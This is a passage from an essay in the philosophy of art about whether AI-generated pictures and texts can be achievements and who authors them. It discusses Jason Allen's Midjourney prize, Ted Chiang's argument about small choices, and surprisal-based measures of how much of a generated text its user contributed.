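The proposal also covers failures. Suppose a detective story ends by revealing that the dog did it. The ending may not work, but it is more inventive than having the butler do it, and Grant thinks this inventiveness can make the story slightly better. An achievement theorist has trouble explaining this, because an achievement requires success. An archer's skillful shot is not an achievement if the wind blows the arrow past the target.

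On this theory, a work is no better for having taken more time or effort, unless the extra work let the maker do something more skillful or imaginative that shows in the result. Currie likewise says that hours of labor alone shouldn't count, although people in experiments often rate a painting higher when told it took longer. Grant admits that perseverance also seems to be an excellence, and Boswell had plenty of it. The theory therefore has to explain why Boswell's perseverance adds nothing to his book while his powers of observation do. Grant has no such explanation, and no general account of what it takes for a work to show an excellence.

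The achievement view does not privilege execution either. Picasso's *Demoiselles d'Avignon* is hasty and inconsistent in style, but Grant credits it with excellence of conception because it was imaginative to paint that way so early in the history of Cubism. Much of that conception, though, lies in decisions about how to break up a face or a body. Nobody could have fully stated those decisions before making the painting, so they count as execution.

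Currie's former theory and Grant's also differ over what happens when a skill becomes common. Currie once imagined a Martian child who independently paints a picture that looks just like *Guernica*, on a planet where everyone paints so well that the adults think nothing of it. He judged the child's picture inferior to Picasso's because he thought merit depended on how far the maker exceeded the ability of those around them. Grant replies that if the child used the same skill and imagination as Picasso, the picture may be just as good, and Martian adults paint better than Picasso. A world in which anyone can get a competent picture in seconds would therefore lower the merit of competent pictures painted by hand on Currie's former theory but not on Grant's, even if it changed how much people noticed or paid for them.

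### The prize at the Colorado State Fair

In August 2022 Jason Allen won first place for amateur digital art at the Colorado State Fair with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a picture he had generated with the program Midjourney. Anthony Cross notes in *Tool, Collaborator, or Participant* that the competition was small, with 21 entrants and a $300 prize. The news still spread widely, and most of the response was hostile. Eisikovits and Stubbs mention that Allen had spent about 80 hours on prompting. He then edited the picture in Photoshop and had a local shop print it on canvas.

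A common complaint was that Allen had deceived the judges, who did not know he had used a generative program. Cross compares this to Dutton's account of forgery, since Allen might have passed off a prompted picture as one he had painted digitally. Cross doubts that Allen meant to. He broke no rule, and he signed the entry "Jason M Allen via Midjourney." But the signature would have informed only people who recognized the name Midjourney, and a judge in 2022 might not have. The judges later said they would have given him the prize anyway. They may have judged the picture without regard to how it was made, as a wearer judges shoes, or they may have thought that getting such a picture out of Midjourney was itself an accomplishment.

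Dutton left room for the second possibility. He expected that speeding up piano recordings might one day become normal, and that listeners would then praise the engineers. New tools change what counts as an achievement, and in his view audiences only need to know what was done. A generated picture with an honest label would therefore satisfy him. Irvin's *Appropriation and Authorship in Contemporary Art* (2005) argues that artists are responsible for choosing the aims of their work, while the nature of forgery fixes the forger's main aim in advance. By that test, Allen's picture isn't a forgery, because he chose his own aim. But someone can be fully responsible for a picture's aims yet contribute little of what makes it good.

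The honest label does not settle what Allen achieved, and Cross thinks the answer depends on the program's role. The program may be a tool, like a camera, though a user cannot predict exactly what a prompt will produce, the way a photographer can in principle predict the effect of a lens filter. Because of this unpredictability, some people see the program as a collaborator, like a studio assistant with some freedom, though a collaborator normally has intentions of its own. On either description, people look for the achievement in the finished picture and then ask how much credit the user deserves for it. Cross thinks this explains much of the anger at Allen, who seemed to deserve less credit than a painter would. The U.S. Copyright Office took a similar approach when it refused to register the picture.

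Cross prefers to treat some generated art as exploration, with the program as a participant. His model is *Rhythm 0* (1974), in which the performance artist Marina Abramović laid out objects, including flowers and a gun, and told the audience to use them on her as they wished. Photographs of the event only document the work. The artist Sofia Crespo similarly asked an image generator for pictures of endangered species. For the Taurus gudgeon, a small Turkish fish, it returned something that didn't look like a fish, because there were hardly any pictures of the species online for it to learn from. The picture matters because it is bad, and Crespo's achievement was thinking of the test. This is a persuasive account of Crespo, but it doesn't help Allen much, since he entered his picture because he thought it looked wonderful. It also puts the value back into the idea, as conceptual art often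 does, and the work might no longer reveal anything if a program with better data drew the gudgeon correctly.

Grant's violin is a closer comparison for Allen's picture. A better program makes a more beautiful picture without more skill from its user, just as a better violin makes a sweeter sound, and on Grant's theory the beauty still counts toward merit. The user adds the excellence of the request and of the choice among results, so Allen's hours count only to the extent that they improved those. But Grant's theory is unclear about how merit depends on skill. He lets the lucky actor's line have merit although no skill produced its timing, yet he explains the worthlessness of the random *Tempest* by the absence of any skill. Perhaps the difference is that the actor was at least performing, whereas nobody was painting the *Tempest*. A prompted picture falls between the two, since somebody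 wanted a picture and picked this one but did not decide where most of the paint would appear.

### Whether a program's choices can be an achievement

The program determined those details, and some philosophers have asked whether its choices could themselves be creative. If so, a generated picture might show excellence that belongs to no human being.

Much of this debate uses an account of creativity by the philosopher Berys Gaut, who holds that a creative product must be valuable and original and that its maker must have worked with what he calls flair. He explains flair by ruling out cases that lack it. Knocking over a pot of paint isn't creative, even if the spill is beautiful. Neither is trying every possible combination until one works, filling in a paint-by-numbers kit, or adding paint until someone takes the picture away, as chimpanzees tend to do. Flair therefore requires a purpose,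 some understanding or skill, judgment in applying any rules, and an ability to evaluate the work while making it. Gaut thought that computers lack flair because they understand nothing.

In *Can AI Create with flair?*, Helliwell (2026) argues that programs can meet these conditions. Image generators use chance, but their training shapes how they use it, so their results are not pure luck. They don't search through every possible picture. Their developers train them rather than write rules for them, and can't predict what they will produce. For evaluation, Helliwell points to generative adversarial networks, in which one part of the program produces pictures and another scores them by how closely they resemble the training examples. Since Gaut sometimes writes "understanding or skill," Helliwell proposes that skill is enough. Great athletes can make poor coaches, which suggests that people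 can do something very well without being able to explain it. Skill in Gaut's sense is a special ability that one can learn and practice, and Helliwell thinks some programs have it.

The argument is strongest against the idea that programs merely follow rules, and weaker on evaluation. In an adversarial network, the scoring part is used during training, but the finished generator normally runs without it, so nothing in the program assesses the particular picture a user receives. A program that inspected and revised its own drafts would meet Gaut's condition better, though it would still be open to question whose standards it was applying. Claire Anscomb's *Creating Art with AI* discusses AICAN, a system trained on 80,000 images from five centuries of Western art. Its developers rewarded it for producing images that its scoring part classified as art but couldn't assign to any established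 style. AICAN's images were new, and the lead developer gave the system sole credit for them. Anscomb argues that because the system has no beliefs or intentions of its own, it was following its developers' reasons and so was not artistically creative.

In *Rule-Bound Creativity and the Art of Artificial Intelligence*, Katherine Thomson-Jones (2026) reaches the same verdict without claiming that rules prevent creativity. Human artists often work creatively under strict rules. She argues that they can do so because they are agents, and that the rules of a generative program only model some of the functions of an agent. Helliwell disagrees with her less than it seems, because she also denies that programs are full agents. Helliwell compares her own view with an argument by the philosophers Adrian Currie and Derek Turner that evolution produces new and valuable things without an agent, and so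 without deserving praise. But if a program deserves no praise, calling it creative does little to show that its work has value under the achievement theory, since an achievement is to somebody's credit.

A program might still have achievements. In *Artificial achievements*, Kieval (2023) argues that AlphaGo's 2016 win over the Go champion Lee Sedol has the essential features of an achievement as the philosopher Gwen Bradford defines them, and that the achievement belongs to AlphaGo itself. In one game the program played a move that no human opponent would have made, and Lee said that it had persuaded him the program was creative. But Bradford traces the value of achievements to the exercise of distinctively human capacities, so a machine's achievement might have no value, and the program's part in making a picture would then not make the picture better. A program's work might also be too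 easy to count as an achievement. In response to Dutton's paper, Walton remarked that an all-powerful God's making of the Grand Canyon would hardly be an achievement, because the result would be "too easy to be impressive." It is not clear whether anything is easy or hard for a program, though beating Lee was at least a task at which earlier programs had failed.

Anscomb thinks that a program can deserve some credit for a picture without being creative, because it determines many of the features people see. How much credit it deserves depends on what makes art valuable. If artistic merit is only beauty, the program deserves a large share. If merit also includes things like insight or originality in dealing with a tradition, the program deserves less, because it contributes fewer of the properties that matter. People who ignore how a work was made should therefore be the most willing to credit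 the program.

Julia Minarik, writing in the Blog of the APA's *Synthetic Disenchantment* (2025), accepts that programs may sometimes be creative but thinks their work is worth less. She imagines two identical red canvases, one by a person and one from an image generator. People appreciate a creative work by working out what its maker chose to do, and she argues they can do this for a person who bent a Polaroid photograph to mark its corner, but not for a program that removes visual noise from a random pattern. As Minarik acknowledges, this seems to be a limit on viewers more than a defect in the picture. Her other reason is that people make things as part of a shared effort to find out what is worth caring about, and a program that feels nothing can't take part. But this applies to a dull human painting as much as to a good one, so it explains a preference for human work better than a difference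 in artistic merit.

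## The argument that ideas are cheap and small choices make the work

When working novelists defend their trade, they usually say that ideas are cheap rather than offer a theory of achievement. The slogan can mean two things, and until recently novelists had little reason to tell them apart.

On the scarcity reading, ideas are plentiful and people able to execute them are rare. This could stop being true if the supply of either changed. On the constitutive reading, a work such as a novel or a painting consists of its executed details, so an idea alone is not yet a work, however brilliant it is. This would hold even if ideas were scarce.

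On both readings, the novelist can refuse the stranger who wants half the money for a premise. The readings have different implications once a machine can execute ideas. If skilled execution was the scarce part, then ideas, and the taste to tell good ones from bad, should become more valuable when execution is easy to get. If the work consists of its details, automation changes who or what supplies them, but an idea without them is still not a work.

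### The scarcity reading when execution gets cheap

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT and DALL-E, openly draws the scarcity reading's conclusion. In Axios' *Altman sees revenge of "idea guy"* (2026), he says he used to find it ridiculous when people had a business idea but no skill to build it. He compares this to having a great idea for a song and needing only "that guy with the guitar" to make it. Now he thinks the idea guys are getting their revenge, because programs can do the building. He mentions a man who used an OpenAI model to write software for one kind of task in a small part of an industry and sold it to 50 people. Miessler (2026), in *The Great Inversion*, also argues that ideas used to be worth little and that AI reversed this.

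Easier execution doesn't obviously make a bare idea valuable, though, because other people can copy it faster than before. In *If execution is no longer the differentiator, what is?*, Belshaw describes someone who tweeted an idea. Days later, a person who had liked the tweet published an article about having built it. Belshaw concludes that taste and speed of learning gain value, which is a more modest claim than Altman's. Altman's own forecasts are also in tension, since *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) predicts both that people will be "limited by good ideas" and that ideas will become wildly abundant in the 2030s. If programs supply the ideas as well, people with good ideas will not keep their advantage for long.

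Good ideas may also depend on having learned to execute. Willison (2026) posted a passage about telling a friend that they can now create any app instantly. The friend says "cool," means to think of an idea, and never builds anything, because most people don't notice which of their problems software could solve. A programmer with a folder of holiday photos to rename immediately notices that software could do it. If that is right, many of the people with the best ideas for a medium have worked in it, and a program that does the work for other people won't give those people the same ideas.

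Sometimes a writer has both the idea and the skill but produces no work. In Literary Hub's *Zachary Mason on Writing In the Voice of AI* (2026), the novelist says that after his first book he wanted to write the stories that AIs would tell themselves, a kind of machine mythology. The idea was interesting, he says, "but it didn't work at all." He returned to it now and then for more than a decade before he saw how to make a book out of something only "peripherally connected to the original premise." The result, *Fabrications*, has fifteen stories and took fifteen years. Mason had a premise and could write, so the scarcity reading doesn't easily explain what he lacked. On the constitutive reading, he lacked the details that would make it a book, and finding them changed the premise.

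### Wendig, Morris and Howey

Novelists who use the slogan against generative programs don't all mean the same thing by it. In a February 2023 post on his blog terribleminds, Chuck Wendig compares ideas to costume jewelry, which depends on how you wear it. He thinks a truly original story idea is close to impossible and that originality comes out in the execution. He adds that executing one idea produces others, just as a drive across the country involves obstacles and sights that aren't in the directions. This is mostly the constitutive reading. Wendig expected the programs to improve a great deal, but he thought this would make their errors harder to see without answering his objection.

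He describes generated work as "all idea, no execution," which isn't quite right, because something produced the sentences in a generated story. He seems to mean that the person who asked for the story executed nothing, which is a complaint more about that person's contribution than about the story.

Cass Morris mixes the two readings. In Scribendi she says that ideas bother her like gnats and that she has to fend off others to finish a project. She suspects that people who seldom have an idea overvalue the one they get. These points are about how plentiful ideas are. But she also says that her half a dozen current ideas are nothing until she can make them work, which is closer to the constitutive reading. She makes a separate claim about labor, that generated work has no value because no human effort went into it.

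Of Morris's points, automation threatens the one about supply. If ideas are worthless only because writing them up takes so long, a novelist with ideas for six books and a program that could write them well would soon have six good books. Morris predicted in 2023 that AI would eventually collapse because ideas alone aren't enough, and she pointed to programs training on their own output. The programs have improved since then, so her case has to rest on what she says about work and effort.

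Hugh Howey, who wrote the *Silo* novels, holds the scarcity reading and draws a conclusion from it that Morris doesn't want to accept. His *Ideas and Execution* begins with the stranger's offer and the standard reply that the idea is the easy part and "execution is everything." He says that every writer he knows will die with books unwritten. Then he describes spending about an hour teaching a chatbot to write a new kind of poetry, with broken lines and odd spacing. He corrected it as his college English professor might have, telling it to let a thought run past the end of a line and to stop dropping the *g* from words ending in *-ing*. It made the changes at once, and Howey concluded that the user is "the idea engine" while the program "just executes, executes, executes." He wouldn't change a thing in its poem about a parent who has lost a child.

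The poems Howey printed support the constitutive reading better than they support his own. In one about an AI afraid of dying, a spark is "ignited by a dance of code." In the poem about the bereaved parent, the world is "fractured by a silent scream." In a third, about an AI that comes back to life, an ember is "rekindled by an ancient spark." Each phrase comes at the same point in its poem, and each poem then moves on to a pair of nouns that are "entwined" or "intertwined." Howey changed only the idea and got nearly the same poem three times. One of his readers remarked on the sameness. A newer program might vary its phrasing more, but here the death of a child hardly affected how the lines were built.

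### Ten thousand choices and a hundred

Ted Chiang gave the fullest argument for the constitutive reading in his New Yorker essay of August 2024. He didn't number his premises, but they go roughly like this:

1. Art results from making a lot of choices. A fiction writer makes a choice, consciously or unconsciously, about almost every word, so a ten-thousand-word story embodies about ten thousand choices.
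2. A hundred-word prompt embodies about a hundred choices.
3. The program must fill in the rest. It can average the choices that other writers have made, which produces bland prose, or mimic a particular writer, which produces derivative prose.
4. The countless small-scale choices in the execution matter as much to the finished work as the few large-scale choices in the conception.
5. So most of what matters in the output came from somewhere other than the prompt, and the output is not the prompter's art.

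Chiang makes two complaints here, that the output isn't interesting and that it isn't the user's. Premise 3 supports the first, but the second doesn't depend on it. He concedes this about pictures when he says that a generated image might be exquisitely rendered and that the person who typed the prompt still couldn't claim credit for the rendering.

Premise 3 is the weakest. A text program tends to choose the likelier next words, which pulls its prose toward the familiar, but it doesn't average whole stories. Howey noticed this pull too. Without other guidance, his chatbot wrote about love and Midjourney drew people facing forward. But instructions and further training can counteract it. Chiang called the generated fiction of 2024 terrible but acknowledged that it might improve. Blind tests are a better guide to whether it has than any argument about averages.

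The counting in premises 1 and 2 is rough, and Chiang says he is oversimplifying. A writer who has typed "once upon a" isn't choosing much by adding "time," while the word "widow" in a prompt rules out most of the stories the program could have produced. A count also doesn't distinguish good writing from bad, since a dull story of ten thousand words involves as many choices as a brilliant one of the same length.

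### Replacing every sentence

Chiang makes a better argument almost in passing. He imagines taking a thriller, a genre not known for its prose, and replacing every sentence with one that means the same. He doubts that the result would be as entertaining. If a neighbor comes to supper in the novel about the widow and the deserter, the chapter might end, "He counted the plates. There were three." Changing this to "On counting the plates, he ascertained that they numbered three" would keep the plot but lose the menace.

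This experiment is a stronger argument than counting choices because it changes only the wording and keeps the premise, plot and information the same. If the book gets worse, the wording must have contributed to its quality. That conclusion doesn't depend on how many choices the author made or how hard they were. Chiang doesn't carry out the experiment, but anyone can try it on a page of a favorite book.

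The test also helps explain why Altman could be right about software and wrong about songs. If somebody rewrote every line of that niche software in equivalent code, its 50 buyers wouldn't notice, because they are paying for the task it performs. A description of the task therefore captures most of what they want. A song has no such description, and it is hard even to say what would count as an equivalent for each phrase of its melody. Some software is harder to describe this way, because players care about how a computer game feels, which can depend on small details of speed and timing.

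Translation is an obvious difficulty for Chiang. A translator replaces every sentence of a thriller with one that means roughly the same, and millions of people have enjoyed Stieg Larsson's Swedish thrillers in English. But a good translator chooses carefully among the equivalents, and for the three plates would look for a sentence that is short and frightening in English. So the test shows that a thriller needs well-chosen sentences, but not that they must be the author's original ones. A second person can make many of the small-scale choices, and readers still treat the book as Larsson's.

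The test also doesn't show that a person has to do the choosing. A generated thriller has particular sentences too, and if replacing them would spoil it, they matter as much as a novelist's do. The test therefore supports premise 4 but leaves open how good a program's sentences can be. It also makes the complaint about credit stronger as programs improve, because a user who contributes only the idea for a thriller is responsible for a smaller share of its quality when the program writes it better.

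Chiang also claims that writing deserves a reader's attention only if somebody put effort into it, and his main example has nothing to do with details. During the Paris Olympics, Google showed an advertisement in which a father uses its chatbot Gemini to write his daughter's fan letter to an athlete. Google withdrew it after a backlash. Chiang says the girl's own letter would probably have been indistinguishable from countless others, and would have been significant because it was heartfelt. The athlete would have lost nothing if the girl had used different sentences that said the same thing. But a letter written by Gemini is not from the girl, and better prose could not make up for that.

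### The kiosk, the coins and the guitar

By the following summer, Chiang had stopped relying on the arithmetic. *Artistic Context, GenAI, and the Dilution of Intention* (Erickson, 2025) reports that he called art a concentrated form of intention. On this view, generative programs dilute intention because they turn small inputs into big outputs. Concentration suits his argument better than a total number of choices, because even a twelve-word poem can be highly concentrated.

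Chiang imagines a kiosk in front of a vast library to show why requesting a book doesn't make someone its author. Someone types in the plot of a book they would like to write, and a librarian behind the kiosk finds the closest match, changes the proper nouns and hands over the text. Chiang says the requester is a plagiarist, perhaps without knowing it, rather than the author, even if every book in the library is out of copyright. He does consider someone who reads the library's books and then writes a clichéd imitation to be an author.

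The kiosk example is convincing about authorship but less so about plagiarism, because the requester gets a whole book that somebody else wrote, while a generated novel usually has no single source. Chiang admits this difference and doesn't think it changes the ethics. But if the librarian wrote a new novel to order, the requester still wouldn't be its author, and the wrong in putting their name on it would be closer to using an unacknowledged ghostwriter than to copying.

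Chiang accepts some outside sources of ideas. Philip K. Dick plotted *The Man in the High Castle* (1962) with the I Ching, the Chinese book of divination. When he needed to decide what happened next, he threw coins, looked up the passage they indicated and worked from that. Chiang considers this legitimate and says a writer could use a generative program the same way, as a prompt for the writer. The I Ching didn't help Dick write faster, and it couldn't have produced a novel for someone who had never written one.

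This example fits badly with premise 4. Dick let the I Ching make large-scale choices but wrote the sentences himself, and Chiang has no doubt that Dick is the author. Chiang says that someone who makes the large-scale choices and has a generator write the sentences is not the author. If large and small choices mattered equally, he should judge the two cases about the same. Part of the explanation may be that the I Ching gives vague advice, so Dick still had to decide what each passage meant for his characters. But Chiang also seems to believe that sentences count for more than plot in prose, which is a stronger claim than the one he states.

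He then borrows from interface design the idea of degrees of freedom, meaning independent ways to adjust something. A pilot's yoke must offer more of them than a steering wheel because an airplane can move in more ways than a car. Pictures can vary in an enormous number of ways, and Photoshop has controls for many of them, while a short text prompt has few. A good interface is also predictable, so that an experienced user knows roughly what each operation will do. Chiang thought in 2025 that no existing generative program met either condition. He also retells a 1953 Roald Dahl story about a novel-writing machine with few controls, whose operator adjusts the humor and pathos with handles and foot pedals.

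Chiang's model of a good new tool is the electric guitar, a comparison he takes from the philosopher Tobias Rees. The guitar gave musicians sounds that led to new genres, but it didn't let them play faster or spare them years of practice. Chiang wants software that works as a new instrument, while Altman's idea guy wants a program that replaces the musician. Chiang doesn't know what his instrument would be, though he says it might involve machine learning but not generative AI. Ruling out generative AI seems too confident, since by his own account nobody can describe the instrument in advance.

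### Whether number, awareness or selection matters

Chiang's critics mostly attacked the 2024 version. In *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Art*, Matteo Wong (2024) asks what ratio of human decisions to canvas size would make something art. By that measure, a Georges Seurat painting made of some 220,000 dabs of paint would contain 220,000 choices. Wong also cites the Impressionists, noting that the French art establishment ridiculed Manet and Monet because their pictures took less labor than academic realism. Simply counting choices would make their looser canvases lesser art, which few people now believe. Wong also points to artists who gave up control to chance.

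This refutes the view that more choices make better art, but not the replacement test, because Monet's pictures would be much worse if someone exchanged his strokes for others that showed the same haystack. A few good choices can matter a great deal. Chiang could accept this, since he says that effort doesn't guarantee a result worth reading. His complaint about a generated picture is that the person who typed a sentence about a knight and a dragon chose none of the strokes.

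Wong also worries that if workers deserve protection from automation because their work embodies many choices, then people who do routine work deserve less protection. Chiang doesn't answer this. The Jacquard loom, which wove patterns from punched cards, became a tool for artists and also put weavers out of work, and the unemployment mattered whether or not the cloth was art. Wong wants to keep the defense of jobs separate from the question of whether a technology can make art. This seems right, so the argument from small choices can't be the basis for a labor policy.

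Henry Oliver (2024), in *Why Ted Chiang was wrong*, objects to the link between writing and effort. He says some pages take hard labor and others come without any conscious effort. Premise 1 already allows for this, since Chiang counts a writer's unconscious choices. But if a phrase that occurs to a novelist is the novelist's choice, it isn't clear why a phrase that appears on the user's screen isn't the user's choice.

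A novelist's unconscious choices come from habits built up through conscious ones, much as a pianist's fingers find the keys after years of thinking about where to put them. A user who accepts a generated phrase relies on a reader's habits instead. Those may be excellent, and good readers can recognize sentences they could never have written. This difference in habits separates the novelist from the user better than originality does, because writers absorb other people's phrases and, as Howey points out, sometimes plagiarize without knowing it. The ability to reject a phrase doesn't separate them, because both have it.

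Chiang and the writer Tim Boucher disagree mainly about whether choosing among outputs is a kind of making. Chiang compares one prompt with one finished painting, and Boucher, in *Yes, AI makes “Art”*, thinks this is the wrong comparison. An artist who uses a generator writes a prompt, looks at the result and tries again, perhaps hundreds of times. Boucher treats each round as a brushstroke on a larger surface he calls the hypercanvas, and thinks a prompt may involve more choice than a stroke of paint.

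He also says that shopping online for a winter coat takes many choices and isn't art. That is a good objection to Chiang's definition, but it also creates a problem for the hypercanvas, because shopping consists of choosing among finished things. Someone who picks a coat after looking at four hundred has chosen carefully but hasn't designed one, since the cut, lining and buttons came with the coat. In the same way, someone who picks one cat in spectacles out of fifty generated cats has accepted many details of its fur without deciding on any of them. The shopper would begin to be a designer by having the collar narrowed, and then perhaps the sleeves.

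Boucher's comparison therefore works when each request alters the previous picture, because earlier decisions remain in the later pictures, as strokes of paint remain in a painting. It works less well when each request starts a new picture, because a rejected picture then contributes only what the user learned from it. The comparison would also be stronger if the work of art were the whole series of pictures and not only the final one.

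### Bennett Miller's hundred thousand images

Chiang makes an exception for the film director Bennett Miller, and Boucher thinks this exception undoes the whole argument. Miller, who directed *Capote* and *Foxcatcher*, interviewed Altman in 2021 for a documentary about AI. Altman then gave him access to an early version of DALL-E, and Miller was among the first ten people outside OpenAI to test it. Gagosian, an international gallery, showed his DALL-E prints in New York in 2023. They look like old photographs, grainy and sepia-toned, but their subjects never existed.

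According to Chiang, Miller wrote detailed prompts, repeatedly had the program revise and manipulate the results, and generated more than a hundred thousand images to get the twenty in the exhibit. Business Insider's report on the New York show also counts twenty prints but puts the total at more than 20,000 images. *By 'giving space' to generative AI* (Jebb, 2025) describes a later show in Paris as a selection from over a hundred thousand images. Miller had by then worked with the program for three years, so the total probably grew between the shows, and Chiang may have paired the later total with the earlier exhibit. By either count, Miller generated more than a thousand images for each print he hung in New York.

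Miller told Artnet News, in *‘Layers Upon Layers of Fiction’*, that what began as a "guessing game type search" turned into a process of endlessly manipulating the program's outputs. That he altered the images, rather than only choosing among them, is probably the best reason for calling him the maker of the pictures. His persistence in going through so many images matters less.

The case is harder to fit to Chiang's 2025 standard that a good tool is predictable, because Miller valued the program for being unpredictable. Jebb reports his view that anyone who tries to make the output as literal as possible is "strangling the medium." Miller compares the work to directing a film, where the director keeps to a vision but wants the actors and the cinematographer to surprise them. One of his prints could be of a prototype space shuttle or the carcass of a beached whale, and a program that did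 exactly as he said would have made him choose between them.

Chiang could reply that a cinematographer's surprises come from someone who is also making choices, while the program's come from chance and its training. But this would count equally against Miller's pictures, and Chiang allows that someone who works as Miller does could deserve to be called an artist. He also makes the more practical point that Miller couldn't get comparable results from later releases of DALL-E, and compares him to someone who had hacked Microsoft Paint into behaving like Photoshop and lost the hack when a new version came out. Chiang takes Miller's difficulty as a sign that OpenAI wasn't building tools for people like him, because most customers want a picture with little effort.

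### What a user could control by the end of 2026

Chiang did allow that someone using an image generator could deserve to be called an artist if the program let them enter tens of thousands of words over many sessions and control the image in very fine detail. He described such a program as something like "Photoshop with a purely textual interface."

Photoshop now has one, or something close to it. Subramaniam (2026), in *New Photoshop innovations bring you more choice and control*, announces a test version of an editor that takes typed requests. In the standard editor, users can select part of a picture and ask for a change there, such as a hat on one person's head, without altering anything outside the selection. They can also draw on the picture, using arrows to show position or rough shapes to show new objects, which partly avoids the limits of words that Chiang complained about. When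 a user edits the whole picture with a typed request in the standard editor, the program keeps each result as a separate layer, so the user can undo one decision without losing the rest. Subramaniam works for Adobe, which makes Photoshop, and a company's description of its own features doesn't establish how often the results match what users imagined.

These tools do well on one of Chiang's two conditions, degrees of freedom, and only partly well on the other, predictability. Someone unhappy with a generated hat can narrow the selection to the brim, generate it again, and then repaint it by hand. The program leaves everything outside the selection unchanged, but the user can't fully predict how it will fill the inside. Even so, someone who works on a picture this way for weeks has met the condition Chiang set in 2024, and he was too pessimistic about whether companies would want to sell such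 tools.

In November 2026, Adobe extended its Creative Agent, which carries out multi-step jobs, across its design software so that professionals can delegate work and direct it (Adobe, 2026). It also previewed a way for other companies' agents to operate the same software. A person can now use Photoshop either to decide every eyelash in a portrait or to order a finished poster. Whether they meet Chiang's condition therefore depends more on what they did in the session than on which program they used.

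Chiang's condition for novels is stricter. He imagined a program that needed a hundred thousand words of prompts to generate the entirely different hundred thousand words of the novel its user envisioned. He couldn't picture what that would look like, and said only that the user might deserve to be called the author. Someone could type that much to a chatbot, and Howey's hour of corrections was a small start, but the prompts and the novel are both made of sentences. A painter can describe a shadow in words and get a shadow, but a novelist who wants one exact sentence has to write it, which leaves the program nothing to do. A novelist who asks for a colder sentence lets the program choose the words. Chiang told Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities in 2025 that he didn't know what a technology for greater control over sentences would be, since a pencil already gives a writer complete control.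 He expects writing with language models to remain a niche, like scanography, the art of making pictures with a digital scanner.

An editor makes fewer of the choices in a book than someone writing it with a pencil, but more than someone who types a one-line request. An editor may question every paragraph of a manuscript, cut a character and insist on a different ending, and these changes may make the book far better. A user who edited a generated novel that thoroughly would shape it more than most people who type prompts shape theirs. But readers don't call the editor the author, even when the writer accepts every change.

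## Measuring how much of a work its user decided

Chiang's count of choices gives every word the same weight. Information theory, the mathematical study of messages that Claude Shannon founded in 1948, can weight each word by how much uncertainty it removes. Since 2024, researchers have used it to estimate how much of a generated text its user supplied.

### Surprisal in place of a count

The weight is a word's surprisal, which measures how improbable the word was at the point where it appeared. Programs that generate text already calculate the necessary probabilities. A word with probability p has a surprisal of log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin toss carries one bit, and each halving of the probability adds another. If "door" has a 40 percent chance of following "the widow opened the," it carries 1.3 bits, and "window," with a 10 percent chance, carries 3.3. "Time" after "once upon a" might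 have a 99 percent chance and carry about a hundredth of a bit. The surprisal of a whole text is the sum of the surprisals of its words, each calculated from the words before it.

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, turned this into a measure of the user's share. They call the user's input x and the finished text y. I(y) is the surprisal of the text when the program has no prompt, and I(y|x) is its surprisal when the program has the user's prompt. A prompt makes the text easier to predict, and they credit the user with the difference:

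human contribution = [I(y) − I(y|x)] / I(y)

Suppose a story has 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) that average 2 bits of information each without a prompt, for a total of 1,000 bits. If the prompt lowers the total to 850 bits, it accounts for 150 bits, so the user's share is 15 percent. The remaining 850 bits come mostly from the program's random draws among likely words.

### How well the formula did in tests

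Xie and colleagues collected 2,000 each of news articles, poems, scientific abstracts and patent abstracts. They had programs write new versions from less and less input, starting with the full text to polish, then a summary, then a title and finally, except for poems, a subject of two to four words. The scores generally fell at each step. Amin, Lu and Yin (2026), in *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, repeated the test on 30 news articles. The average share was 85 percent for polished drafts, 71 percent for summaries, 54 percent for titles and 49 percent for subjects.

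Half the credit for an article seems far too much for someone who typed a subject of at most four words. *Value Over Language Model* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) attributes this to I(y), which is calculated as if the program had no context. Even users who make the least effort ask for a particular kind of text, such as a news article or a poem, so a user who asks for news gets credit for everything that makes the text sound like news.

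A program's standard responses also raise the score. If a program answered every request for a story about a lighthouse with the same story, the prompt would make that story perfectly predictable. I(y|x) would then be zero and the user's share would be 100 percent, although the user had thought only of a lighthouse. The formula separates what follows from the prompt from what is due to chance, so it credits the user with the program's standard way of responding. The order of the scores is therefore more reliable than the scores themselves.

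Xie and colleagues also compared the formula with human judgment. Three people looked at 1,500 pairs of texts with their prompts and chose the text in each pair with more human contribution. The majority agreed with the formula on 95.93 percent of the pairs. This is weaker support than it seems, because the two texts in each pair had scores more than ten percentage points apart. The instructions also defined human contribution as the share of the information that came from the human input, so the judges were estimating by eye what the formula calculates, not assessing whether that is a good definition. Amin and colleagues add that someone who supplies a summary gives the program both more information and more of the article's substance than someone who supplies a title, so agreement on such pairs can't show which of the two the formula measures.

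The test on real conversations with ChatGPT has a similar weakness. As expected, requests to edit a text generally scored higher than requests for creative writing. Xie and colleagues give one example of each, an editing request at 92.86 percent and a creative writing request at 16.14 percent. They had to calculate these scores with a different program, Llama 3, because users can't see ChatGPT's probabilities. In their other tests, swapping programs kept the scores in the same order, but the second decimal place means little.

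The score also measures the user's share of a text's information rather than the amount the user contributed. When Xie and colleagues asked for longer texts from the same titles, the user's share fell. In the invented example, if the same prompt produced 5,000 tokens and still accounted for 150 bits, the share would drop from 15 percent to 1.5 percent. A poet who has a chatbot polish four lines might score 90 percent on a text containing 100 bits of information. That share is much higher than the storyteller's 15 percent, but the poet contributed only 90 bits, compared with the storyteller's 150.

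### Why short prompts give similar results

A user's share is low when a small contribution is spread over a long text. Max Kreminski, a computer scientist who designs tools for writers, argued in *The Dearth of the Author in AI-Supported Writing* (2024), a few months before Chiang's essay, that people dislike much generated writing for this reason. Kreminski counts decisions much as Chiang does, with at least 1,500 in a 1,500-word piece, minus a few that grammar forces on the writer. Someone who gets those 1,500 words from a one-sentence request has made far fewer, and Kreminski describes the user's intent as "stretched so thinly" that the author seems barely present.

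The argument came from inside the industry. The longer version, Kreminski's *Endless Forms Most Similar*, lists an affiliation with Midjourney, whose program Jason Allen used to make his prize-winning picture. According to their online CV, Kreminski directed Midjourney's Storytelling Lab from 2023 to 2025 and then moved to Cornell Tech.

The longer paper explains why short prompts to the same program tend to give similar results, starting with a problem from video games. Game designers often write programs that generate planets or creatures by combining parts at random. Kate Compton, who worked on *Spore*, pointed out that such a program can easily make ten thousand bowls of oatmeal, each with the oats in different positions, but people will still see the same bowl ten thousand times.

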